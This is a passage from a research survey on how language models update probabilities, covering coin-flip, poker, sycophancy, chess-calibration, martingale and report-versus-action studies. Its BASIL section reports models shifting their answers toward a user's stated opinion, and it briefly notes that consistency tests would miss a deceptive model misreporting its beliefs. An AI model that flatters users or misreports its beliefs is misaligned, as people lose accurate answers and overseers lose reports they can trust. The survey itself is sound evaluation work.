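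Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. This may be because people write "heads" more often than "tails", which would make the preference reasonable for predicting text but not coin flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt, for example that it lands on heads 20% of the time, had little effect on models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. They still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%.

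Showing the models actual flips worked better. As few as three flips improved the predictions significantly, though even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule when they update, and that most of the remaining error comes from a bad prior.

Another of their experiments makes that conclusion look too generous for some of the models. It used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. They compared each model with a procedure that keeps a running count of heads and tails, and multiplies both counts by a number γ before adding each new flip:

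heads count = γ × old heads count + 1 if the new flip is heads

tails count = γ × old tails count + 1 if the new flip is tails

The estimate is the heads count divided by the total. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin whose bias never changes. With a smaller γ, older flips count for less, and after a long sequence the total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recent flips the estimate reflects. The last column below shows how far a single head would move an estimate of 50% at that point.

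| Model | Best-fitting γ | Flips remembered | Estimate after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 56% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 77% |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 85% |

After 50 flips, a Bayesian who assumed a constant bias would move from 50% to 51%. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, which is fair for the top three rows but not for a model with a memory of one or two flips. Such a model gives the latest flip far too much weight and the earlier ones almost none.

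Some discounting is reasonable because the coin in this experiment did change, but one change in 100 flips would not justify forgetting everything except the last flip or two. The researchers also checked whether attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, explains how well it estimates the bias. The total attention on a block of flips had almost no correlation with the quality of the estimate (0.02 for one block and −0.03 for the other).

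### Poker hands

Unlike a coin flip, an opponent's bet in poker has to be interpreted. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 reports from Llama-3.1-70B about what an opponent held in two-player poker. They calculated two reference posteriors. One uses only the cards, counting the hands the opponent could have, and the other also updates on how the opponent has played.

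The model's reports were closer to the cards-only reference, which suggests that it underused the opponent's actions. However, the two distances differed by only 0.014 on the Jensen–Shannon scale (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017), and a report can be slightly closer to one reference while being far from both. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the reference gave 66%, so its odds were too low by a factor of about 9. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect.

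The paper describes "belief inertia", even though the model's updates were three to six times too large. Both descriptions fit because the updates had almost no relation to the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06 between the model's changes and the Bayesian ones. In a regression, the fitted weight on the evidence is this correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the model's updates to that of the Bayesian ones. If that ratio was three to six, the weight was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The model therefore gave the evidence too little weight (conservatism) even though its updates were too large (overreaction).

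The second reference also depends on an assumption about how the opponent plays each kind of hand. A bet from a cautious player is much stronger evidence of a good hand than a bet from someone who bluffs constantly. If the model's estimate rested on a different assumption about the opponent, part of the gap would come from that difference rather than from a failure to update.

### Updates scored against the model's own likelihoods

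Evidence in ordinary language often has no agreed likelihood ratio. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues calculated the ratio from the model's own probabilities. For novelists, one of their ten categories, they measured the prior as the probability the model assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is". For the posterior, they put a sentence about preferring social observers before the same words. For the likelihood, they named the novelist first and measured the probability of the phrase about social observers. They used a separate instance of the model for each measurement.

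For two authors c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, the two sizes of update are

expected update = ln( P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) )

observed update = ln( P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ) − ln( P(c₁) / P(c₂) )

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of classes, evidence and conversation history. The table gives this coefficient for the smaller and larger model the paper lists for each family. The table also gives the slope of observed on expected updates, which corresponds to the weight b, and the share of updates in the right direction.

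| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

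Every slope is below 0.5. If a phrase is four times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", seeing the phrase should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by 4. The larger Llama model's slope implies that it multiplies them by only 1.9.

Some of this apparent conservatism could be a statistical artefact, because the probability of a phrase is a noisy measure of a likelihood, and noise in the expected updates flattens the fitted slope. If that noise is unrelated to the noise in the observed updates, the true slope lies between the fitted slope and the fitted slope divided by the squared correlation. For the larger Llama model, that range is 0.46 to 0.84. The upper end stays below 1 for the larger model in every family, so such noise can't fully explain the conservatism of these models. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the range is 0.35 to 1.54, so noise could explain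 all of it.

Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lower for less probable evidence phrases. They suspect the shortfall occurs because their evidence phrases are much less probable than the class names, but they leave the question open.

The coefficient is a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that consistently moved only a hundredth as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. The coefficient is also a poor measure of the weight a model puts on its prior. The observed update is what remains after subtracting the full prior log odds, so any part of the prior that the model neglects appears as scatter.

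Larger models had higher coefficients, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Gupta and colleagues tested the Pythia family on coin flips and found no such benefit. The 12-billion-parameter version was mostly further from the correct distribution than the smaller ones. The two results are compatible because the first study measured correlation between updates, while Gupta and colleagues measured distance from the correct distribution.

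### The information processing gap

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. They scored each by its *information processing gap*, which they describe as the deviation from a Bayesian update. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team asks the model for its priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiplies them, and measures the KL divergence between the result and the model's posterior.

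The idea of an "information processing rule" goes back to a 1988 paper by the statistician Arnold Zellner. It covers any procedure that turns a prior and data into a posterior. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) gives Zellner's criterion, which compares the information coming out of the procedure with the information going in. Writing q for the reported distribution and averaging over q,

gap = average of [ ln q(H) + ln P(E) ] − average of [ ln P(H) + ln P(E | H) ]

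P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) is the posterior given by Bayes' rule, so this gap is the KL divergence of that posterior from q. It is zero only when the report follows Bayes' rule. For the woman with one positive mammogram, a report of 50% has a gap of 0.55 and a report of 3.1% has a gap of 0.03. The gap is never negative, so it measures how far a report departs from Bayes' rule but not in which direction.

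Chen and colleagues found that some ways of incorporating evidence were nearly Bayesian, while others looked like learned rules of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own numbers. The researchers infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so exact calculation from it carries the error into the result.

For example, a model might receive two positive mammogram reports, the second a photocopy of the first. It might give each report a likelihood ratio of 10 when asked about them separately, and combining both ratios with the prior would produce a posterior of 50%. If asked directly about the patient with both reports in view, it might account for the duplication and answer 12%. The 12% answer has the larger gap, but it is much closer to the correct posterior of 9.2%.

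### A user's opinion as evidence

*BASIL* also checks a model against its own probabilities, but it mainly studies what happens when someone adds an opinion. Atwell and colleagues used three tasks: forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a given country. For each outcome, they compared the model's stated posterior with the *implied posterior*, which follows from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

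They asked for the posterior in three versions of the prompt: one with no opinion, one saying that a named third person believed X, and one in which the user claimed to believe X. An opinion can be real evidence, so some movement towards it may be justified. The third-person version controls for this. They measured *sycophancy*, or undue agreement with the user, as the further shift when the user holds the opinion.

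The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the stated and implied posteriors when no opinion is given, then the two shifts in log odds. The last column shows what a report of 50% would become after the extra shift for the user.

| Model | Distance from own Bayesian posterior | Shift for a third person | Extra shift for the user | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.307 | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
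| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.293 | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.454 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 0.257 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.197 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the most recent of these models, treated the user's opinion and a stranger's almost the same, while the smallest Llama multiplied the odds by 3.2 when the opinion was the user's. The control is imperfect because the third person is identified only by a common first name, and a model could reasonably assume that the user knows more about the situation than a stranger.

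The distances in the second column are large for every model, even when no one has offered an opinion. They also depend on how the question is asked. When Atwell and colleagues asked how many times out of ten the model would call the outcome true, the distance rose from 0.197 to 0.420 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.269 to 0.498 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' answers to this question, like counts of repeated yes-or-no answers, may not be posteriors.

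When a user's opinion was added, GPT-4o-mini's average distance from its implied posterior fell by only 0.012, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. The distance grew by 0.097 where the original report was already higher than the implied posterior and fell by 0.104 where it was lower. Atwell and colleagues call these cases over-updating and under-updating, and they treat the improvement as accidental, because agreeing with the user happens to offset another fault.

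The signs of these effects are nearly automatic, because an opinion in favour of X pushes reports up, which increases the error when they are already too high. The labels are also imprecise, since a report above the implied posterior counts as over-updating even if the evidence should have *lowered* the probability. That can happen in the third task, where the evidence is just the name of a country. The implied posterior also never includes the opinion, so a model that treats the opinion as modest evidence, as a sensible person might, gets a worse score.

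### Consistent and still wrong

A model's posterior can be consistent with its own prior and likelihoods and still be far from the exact posterior. The comparisons by Atwell, Chen and Imran and their colleagues cannot detect this error. How the error changes as evidence accumulates depends on whether the prior or the likelihood ratio is wrong.

The table shows two such models on a series of independent mammograms, all positive. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but each uses a wrong number. One starts from a prior of 5% instead of 1%. The other has the right prior but multiplies the odds by 5 instead of 10 for each positive test.

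| Positive tests | Exact posterior | Wrong prior | Wrong likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 84.0% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 98.1% | 55.8% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 86.3% |

The wrong prior adds a fixed 1.65 to the log odds, which enough evidence eventually outweighs, while the wrong likelihood ratio subtracts another 0.69 with every test. The model with the wrong prior is therefore far less accurate than the other after one test, but much more accurate after three. If Gupta and colleagues are right to blame the prior, more coin flips will fix the problem, whereas a model that misjudges each piece of evidence can get further from the truth as evidence accumulates.

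Agreement can also come partly from the questioning itself, because a model can adjust its posterior to fit likelihoods it has already stated. In the hospital example, Vitali and Banaji found that question order shifted posteriors more for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.74) than for people (0.33).

### Why the studies disagree on direction

The models that Imran and colleagues tested updated too little, while the poker agent updated too much and several of Gupta and colleagues' models overreacted to the latest coin flip. These results may differ partly because the studies used evidence of different strengths.

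Suppose a model adds 1 to the log odds whenever evidence favours a hypothesis, however strong the evidence is. From a prior of 50%, it always reports 73%. The correct posterior is 60% when the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the model overreacts, but 91% when the ratio is 10, so the model is conservative. It would therefore appear to overreact in a study that used mostly weak evidence and appear conservative in one that used mostly strong evidence.

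Ilanyan and Jain's poker agent behaved roughly like this, with updates of nearly fixed size. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model that forecast numerical series. The series differed in how long shocks last, and the model overreacted to the latest value in all six conditions. It overreacted most when shocks fade quickly, which is when the latest value is least useful for predicting the next ones, and least for random walks, in which shocks are permanent. People showed the same pattern in the experiment that this one copied.

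The weight models give to evidence also depends on its source. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) had language models play households and CEOs who revise their expectations after news. In both roles, the models gave much more weight to individual signals than to aggregate ones, and a second signal reduced the weight they gave to the first. That reduction is a mistake if the signals are independent, but correct if they partly repeat each other.

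When the evidence is given in numbers, the prompt contains the likelihood ratio, and models usually fail by leaving out the prior or getting the arithmetic wrong. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which stating a problem as counts of people, like the 1,000 women in the screening programme, reduced base-rate neglect in both humans and language models. When the evidence is given in words, the model has to estimate how strong it is. Researchers who then take the likelihood from phrase probabilities add noise that makes any model look more conservative.

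Newer models also make different mistakes from older ones. GPT-3.5 usually left out the prior in the bingo-cage problem and GPT-4 almost never did, so a finding of base-rate neglect can go out of date within one generation. Training also matters. In the coin experiment, instruction tuning shortened the memory of Llama and Gemma but lengthened that of Mistral. Imran and colleagues tested only models without instruction tuning.

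Turning on a model's reasoning mode corrects much of this misweighing when the numbers are available. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and follows it gives the prior and the evidence a weight of 1 each, and in ProteinWorld turning reasoning on brought the error close to zero. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) likewise attributes most of the benefit of long reasoning to better inference from the evidence, and finds only limited gains in choosing what evidence to collect.

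But when the prompt leaves out the likelihood ratio, a model has to estimate it, however careful its arithmetic. Reasoning models still overreacted to new data in the search tasks of *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026). A researcher could separate errors in estimating the likelihood ratio from errors in combining it with the prior by giving one model the same cases twice and fitting the weights on the prior and the evidence each time. The first version would give the likelihoods as numbers, and the second would describe evidence in words whose likelihood ratio is known from data.

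## Calibration against outcomes and agreement with actions

An agent that reports probabilities and also makes choices may be poorly calibrated, for example if events to which it gives 80% happen much less often than that. Its choices may also be inconsistent with the probabilities it reports, even when every report is exact.

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, demonstrates the second failure with two simple systems. A hidden rule, equally likely to be "copy" or "flip", determines what happens to a bit (a 0 or a 1). Both systems see one example, which reveals the rule, and update by Bayes' theorem. If the example is a 0 turning into a 1, both correctly report a 100% probability of "flip". Each must then apply the rule to a new bit. System A uses its posterior and is always right. System B copies the bit whatever its posterior, so it is wrong every time the rule is "flip".

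A and B give identical reports, so no test of the reports can tell them apart. Wu concludes that a correct posterior does not show that a system uses it for anything else. The argument does not show that language models resemble system B, or how often they might. Wu points out that it also does not refute a theory that specifies actions, losses and a decision rule along with the posterior. Such a theory predicts choices, and B's choices would contradict it whenever the rule was "flip".

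An agent's actions can also agree with its reports when those reports are poorly calibrated. Suppose an agent reports an 80% probability of cancer after every positive mammogram and books treatment each time. Treatment is a sensible response to an 80% probability, but only 9% of these women have cancer.

### Calibration at the moment of action

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested calibration with a chess variant in which either player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player can do this from the fourth turn on, and again 15 moves after each transfer. Capturing the opponent's royal piece, called the Regent, wins the game. Each turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent, and the game's log showed afterwards which piece it was. The opponent was a fixed program that did not try to infer the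 model's beliefs.

Joshi ran most of the tests on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and looked at captures of pieces that the model had given at least a 50% chance of being the Regent. None of the 22 such captures in the first batch of games took the Regent, and only 1 of the 40 in the second batch did. A calibrated model would have taken the Regent in at least 31 of the 62 captures on average.

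Joshi also collected smaller samples from four other configurations.

| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Correct captures | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
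| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

The first three rows show clear overconfidence, since their intervals lie below 50%. The samples in the last two rows are too small to tell whether those rows are calibrated.

Checking calibration only in the cases where an agent acts can reveal an error that cancels out in the average over all its reports. Suppose an agent reports 90% in 1,000 cases and the event happens in 900 of them, so its overall calibration is perfect. It acts in only 50 of the cases, and the event happens in 15 of those. Its reports are then 60 points too high when it acts and about 3 points too low in the other 950 cases.

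Selecting cases this way is fair only if the selection uses only information the agent had. Exact posteriors stay calibrated in any group of cases that someone picks using only the evidence behind those posteriors. Exact posteriors would look overconfident if a researcher picked the games the model went on to lose. In Joshi's experiment, the model selected the moments itself by deciding to capture, so it had all the information used in the selection.

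Captures are unusual moments, though, because none can take the Regent while it is still the opponent's king and the ordinary rules of check apply. Joshi compared the model with a uniform guess, which gives each remaining enemy piece the same probability. On captures in the first batch, the uniform guess had a Brier score of 0.020, which implies that only 1–2% of all captures took the Regent. The model's confident captures took the Regent no more often than that, so its confidence did not visibly help predict which captures would win.

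Flash-Lite's own Brier score on those captures was 0.145, about seven times as high. The confident captures accounted for 99.3% of the difference between the two scores, and for 98.7% in the second batch. Joshi takes this as a sign that the model fails specifically when it acts on a belief about something hidden. However, the difference is concentrated in these captures partly because the Brier score squares errors, so a wrong report of 80% adds 64 times as much to the score as a wrong report of 10%.

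The reports were also poor on other turns. From the eighth half-move on, they scored worse than the uniform guess by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other. An earlier average had hidden this too, because it included the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent. That average put the model level with the uniform guess.

None of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess against this opponent. The best report was therefore usually a spread of low probabilities, and the model's error was being more confident than its information allowed. Some positions probably do contain clues about the Regent, because the stronger models' confident captures hit it much more often than captures in general did.

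Flash-Lite is a poor model to generalise from. It had the worst calibration of 15 models in a separate benchmark of confidence in answers. Only 61% of its answers during games had a valid format, so the scored turns are not a random sample of its turns.

The model's moves had little to do with the probabilities it reported. Joshi examined 91 captures made on turns when the model had named at least two candidates for the Regent. In 74% of them, the model captured a piece that wasn't on its list, which is about the rate expected by chance. These captures may still have been rational, because taking an undefended rook is useful whether or not it is the Regent. In one game, the model gave two squares 70% and 20%, assigned no probability to a third, and then captured the piece on the third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won, and scoring only the results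 of games would have counted this as a success.

### The martingale test

In a laboratory, an agent's reports and choices influence each other over many rounds. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* studies how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best recipe for a chemical reaction or the best variant of a protein. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed three to ten experiments and then saw the results.

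The models never reported probabilities. Another model, GPT-5-mini, estimated from their reasoning what probability they assigned to each option, such as each of 12 ligands, being in the best recipe. Errors in these "stated beliefs" may therefore come from GPT-5-mini's estimates.

To compare the beliefs with outcomes, the researchers counted an option as good if its average result was in the top third. The beliefs ranked good options above the others somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The calibration error was about 0.29, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence by the models, the judge or both.

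Most of the calibration error of 0.29 probably arises because the judge answered one question (is this option part of the best recipe?) and was scored on another (is this option good on average?). Its probabilities for the options within one component had to add up to 100%, but about a third of the options counted as good. With 20 amino acids to choose from, the average probability is 5%, so the calibration error must be at least 0.28 however the judge distributes its probabilities. Averaged over all the options in the six datasets, the minimum is about 0.26. The AUROC is less affected because it depends only on the order of the options.

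The study's evidence about updating is stronger. It rests on the fact that a Bayesian cannot predict the direction of her own next update. Before the woman in the screening programme has her mammogram, her probability of cancer is 1%. There is a 9.8% chance that the test will be positive and raise it to 9.2%, and a 90.2% chance that it will be negative and lower it to 0.11%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 1% again. In general,

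average of the next posterior, given the evidence so far = current posterior

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. To test for it, researchers collect many updates and fit a line:

next belief − current belief = slope × current belief + constant

The slope should be zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which suggests that earlier evidence moved them too far. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which researchers call entrenchment.

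A second version of the test compares how much an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in all the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a Bayesian, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. An agent that goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50% has a total movement of 0.36 but no fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian can do this occasionally, but an agent that does it regularly is overreacting.

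Measurement noise makes both tests unreliable. If the judge reads a belief as too high in one round, the next reading will probably be lower, and this looks like overreaction even if the belief never changed. To correct the slope, the researchers used the belief from one round earlier, whose reading error should be unrelated to the errors in the current change:

corrected slope = covariance(change, previous belief) / covariance(current belief, previous belief)

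The correction was tested on a simulated Bayesian agent with noisy readings. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have wrongly indicated overreaction. The corrected slope was 0.002, with an interval that included zero.

After the correction, the models still overreacted on every dataset. Their beliefs moved about three times as far on the first update as on later ones.

Two other explanations are hard to rule out fully. The correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated across rounds, but a judge that misreads a model's style of argument may repeat the mistake for several rounds. If such errors fade gradually, they would still push the corrected slope below zero. Beliefs can also fall back because they started out too extreme, even if every update follows Bayes' rule. If a doctor starts at 5% instead of 1% for the women in the screening programme, the doctor's average posterior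 after the test falls to 3.9%. A bad chemical prior cannot explain the whole effect, though, because the models also overreacted when the prompt replaced the chemistry with unrelated words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini".

The researchers also inferred beliefs from the models' choices, by counting how often each batch used each option and smoothing the counts. These inferred beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the judge's probabilities, which is probably somewhat too high because the judge could see which experiments the model had finally chosen. But the judge did not simply copy those choices, since in 35% of batches the model never chose a value the judge had rated most probable.

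Such a choice can be sensible, because testing the current favourite is not always the best way to learn something. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts and tried to do it, but did it badly. The candidates they proposed stayed unusually close to ones they had already tested, and a stated aim to explore did not predict how novel the proposals would be.

### Testing reports without knowing the agent's preferences

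An action can look inconsistent with a report because the observer is wrong about the agent's preferences. A doctor who orders more tests at a 3% probability of cancer may be very worried about missing a case. Yamin and colleagues devised a test of reports that works for any preferences of this kind.

They ask whether the choices could come from a near-rational agent that really holds the reported probabilities. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the agent values each action a at

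V(a) = p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy)

where u is how good that action would be in each case. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest value. A near-rational one may choose at random, with probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) V(a) − C(q)

C is a penalty that can, for example, make the agent spread its choices over several actions. Neither u nor C has to be known, but u can depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If u could also depend on the patient's other features, any behaviour would be consistent with some set of preferences.

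This definition has two testable consequences. The patient's details affect the agent's choice only through p, so among patients with the same report, the choice should give no further information about who is ill. If a model reports 30% for a group of patients, but illness is present in 50% of those it diagnoses and only 20% of those it does not, its choices contain information about illness that its reports omit.

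Choices should also shift towards actions that are relatively better for ill patients as p rises. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reports from lowest to highest into five groups and used a program to search for any relative values of the actions that would produce this shift. A model fails only if no such values exist.

Reports equal to the exact posterior would automatically pass the first test, for the same reason that exact posteriors stay calibrated at moments of action. We can therefore use the test to detect that a report is missing information without computing the posterior.

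Yamin and colleagues gave four model configurations 200 cases in each of four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They asked for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how badly, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict who was ill, first from the report alone and then from the report and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

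| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3% |

The reduction was largest for heart disease (16.3% on average) and smallest for fever (2.1%). The reports still did not pass after recalibration. On the second test, 9 of the 16 combinations clearly shifted in the right direction, 6 were compatible with no shift, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed.

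Violations of around 5% are small enough that noise could explain some of them. If a model rounds 27% to 30%, or gives a slightly different number each time, its action will provide some information about its belief beyond the number it reports. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reduces this problem by asking for each probability five times, in a context that mentions no actions or payoffs, and averaging the answers before comparing them with decisions.

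A model that halved every probability before reporting it would do as well on both tests as an honest one, since the halved numbers carry the same information and keep the same order. The tests therefore cannot replace checking calibration. Yamin and colleagues add that the tests would not catch a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver. Wu's system B would also pass the first test, because it always copies the bit and so its choices reveal nothing about the hidden rule. An observer could recognise system B because its choices never shift with its reports.

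### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, 2025) found much larger discrepancies with a stricter test. They gave seven models three situations in which a probability implies something about what to do. The strongest of the seven were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much weaker than current models.

In one experiment, a model estimated the probability of a future event, then saw a market price and had $100 to bet. If the model's probability p is above the price m, it should bet on "yes". To maximise expected money, it should bet everything. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m), which is a third, or $33, for a fair coin priced at 25%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models solved the coin problem perfectly. On real forecasting questions, each model bet on the side implied by its own estimate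 at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases.

Some of these errors may come from misunderstanding the bet. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on "no" when the price is 70%, even though "yes" is more likely. A model that always bets on the more likely outcome will get this wrong. The coin problem would not reveal this mistake, because heads and tails are equally likely.

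In the second situation, the model was asked a trivia question and given a reliable search tool, which it was told to use only if unsure. In the third, the user told the model that its answer was wrong. Both concern confidence in an answer, not a posterior for a hypothesis. Pal and colleagues tested only whether models searched less and kept their answers more often when their confidence was higher, without assuming a correct level of confidence at which a model should search or change its answer. Most models did, but the relation was moderate at best, and in the search test it was close to zero for a few combinations of model and question format.

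Good calibration did not ensure consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one clear example, as it was well calibrated but sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Across models, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 over the experiments and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. With only seven models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.4, so these results cannot rule out a moderate relation.

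Pal and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring confidence.

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Consistency with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Written numbers | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Written numbers were much better calibrated than token probabilities but agreed less with what the models did. The agreement figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers used repeated sampling only in the experiment where users challenged an answer, and written numbers only in those on betting and searching.

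These results are compatible with the small violations in the clinical study. Yamin and colleagues allow for any preferences and considerable randomness, so they count an action against a model only if no near-rational agent could have produced the pattern. Pal and colleagues set the goal of each bet themselves and compare the model's choice with the single best answer. The clinical study also used newer models.

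### One belief behind many answers

If a model's reports and actions are both noisy signs of the same belief, neither should be treated as the belief itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict everything a model said and did about that case. Each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

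Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The decisions came in several equivalent forms. Acting above a probability of 33%, for example, is the same policy as treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or taking a bet at 2:1 odds. Smolin and Wilder modelled each yes-or-no decision as

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

where z is the hidden belief, and α and β are constants for that question. A large β means that the model acts almost exactly when z passes a fixed value.

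The researchers estimated z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas not used to fit the formula. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable. The probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of z, especially for the strongest models.

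This weakens the general claim that models' reports have little to do with their choices, but it doesn't change the finding that older models failed. It is not evidence that z is correct.

A report can also differ from an action because the agent's beliefs changed between the two. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks agents as they reason about which of four moves to make. Before any reasoning, the agents gave the move they eventually made an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a random guess. Their preferred move then changed six times on average before it settled. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that beliefs change substantially during reasoning. A probability collected before the agent starts to reason may therefore accurately reflect a belief that the agent no longer holds when it acts.

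## What an error in a reported posterior costs a decision rule

When a program applies a threshold rule to a model's reported posterior, the model supplies only the number, and the rule determines the action. An error in the number therefore makes the decision worse only if it puts the number on the wrong side of the threshold.

### From costs to a threshold

Shaikh studies a small model that can finish a task itself or hand it to a stronger model. The exact posterior probability that the small model's answer will be correct, given the evidence so far, is b. The loss is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0.15 for handing over. The stronger model gets 10% of tasks wrong.

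expected cost of finishing = 1 − b

expected cost of handing over = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25

Finishing has a lower expected cost than handing over when b is above 0.75, so the program should hand over below that threshold. In general, the threshold is the stronger model's success rate minus the ratio of the handover fee to the cost of an error. If an error cost 10 instead of 1, the same fee would matter less and the threshold would rise to 0.885.

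Other decisions involve two kinds of mistake, a false alarm and a miss. Acting is then right when the probability exceeds

threshold = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* gives its models a worked example in which the probability is 30%, a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 80. The expected cost is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so acting is better. The decision requires both costs, because if a false alarm cost 40, the expected cost of acting would be 28 and holding back would be better at the same probability.

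Researchers can also infer from a model's decisions how much worse it treats a miss than a false alarm. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, looks for the threshold on a model's reported probabilities that best reproduces its referrals, then converts that threshold into a ratio of the two losses. Errors in the reports carry over into the ratio. If a model refers patients above a 20% risk but reports every risk 10 points too high, its inferred threshold will be 30%. The model will then seem to treat a miss as 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, when the correct figure is 4.

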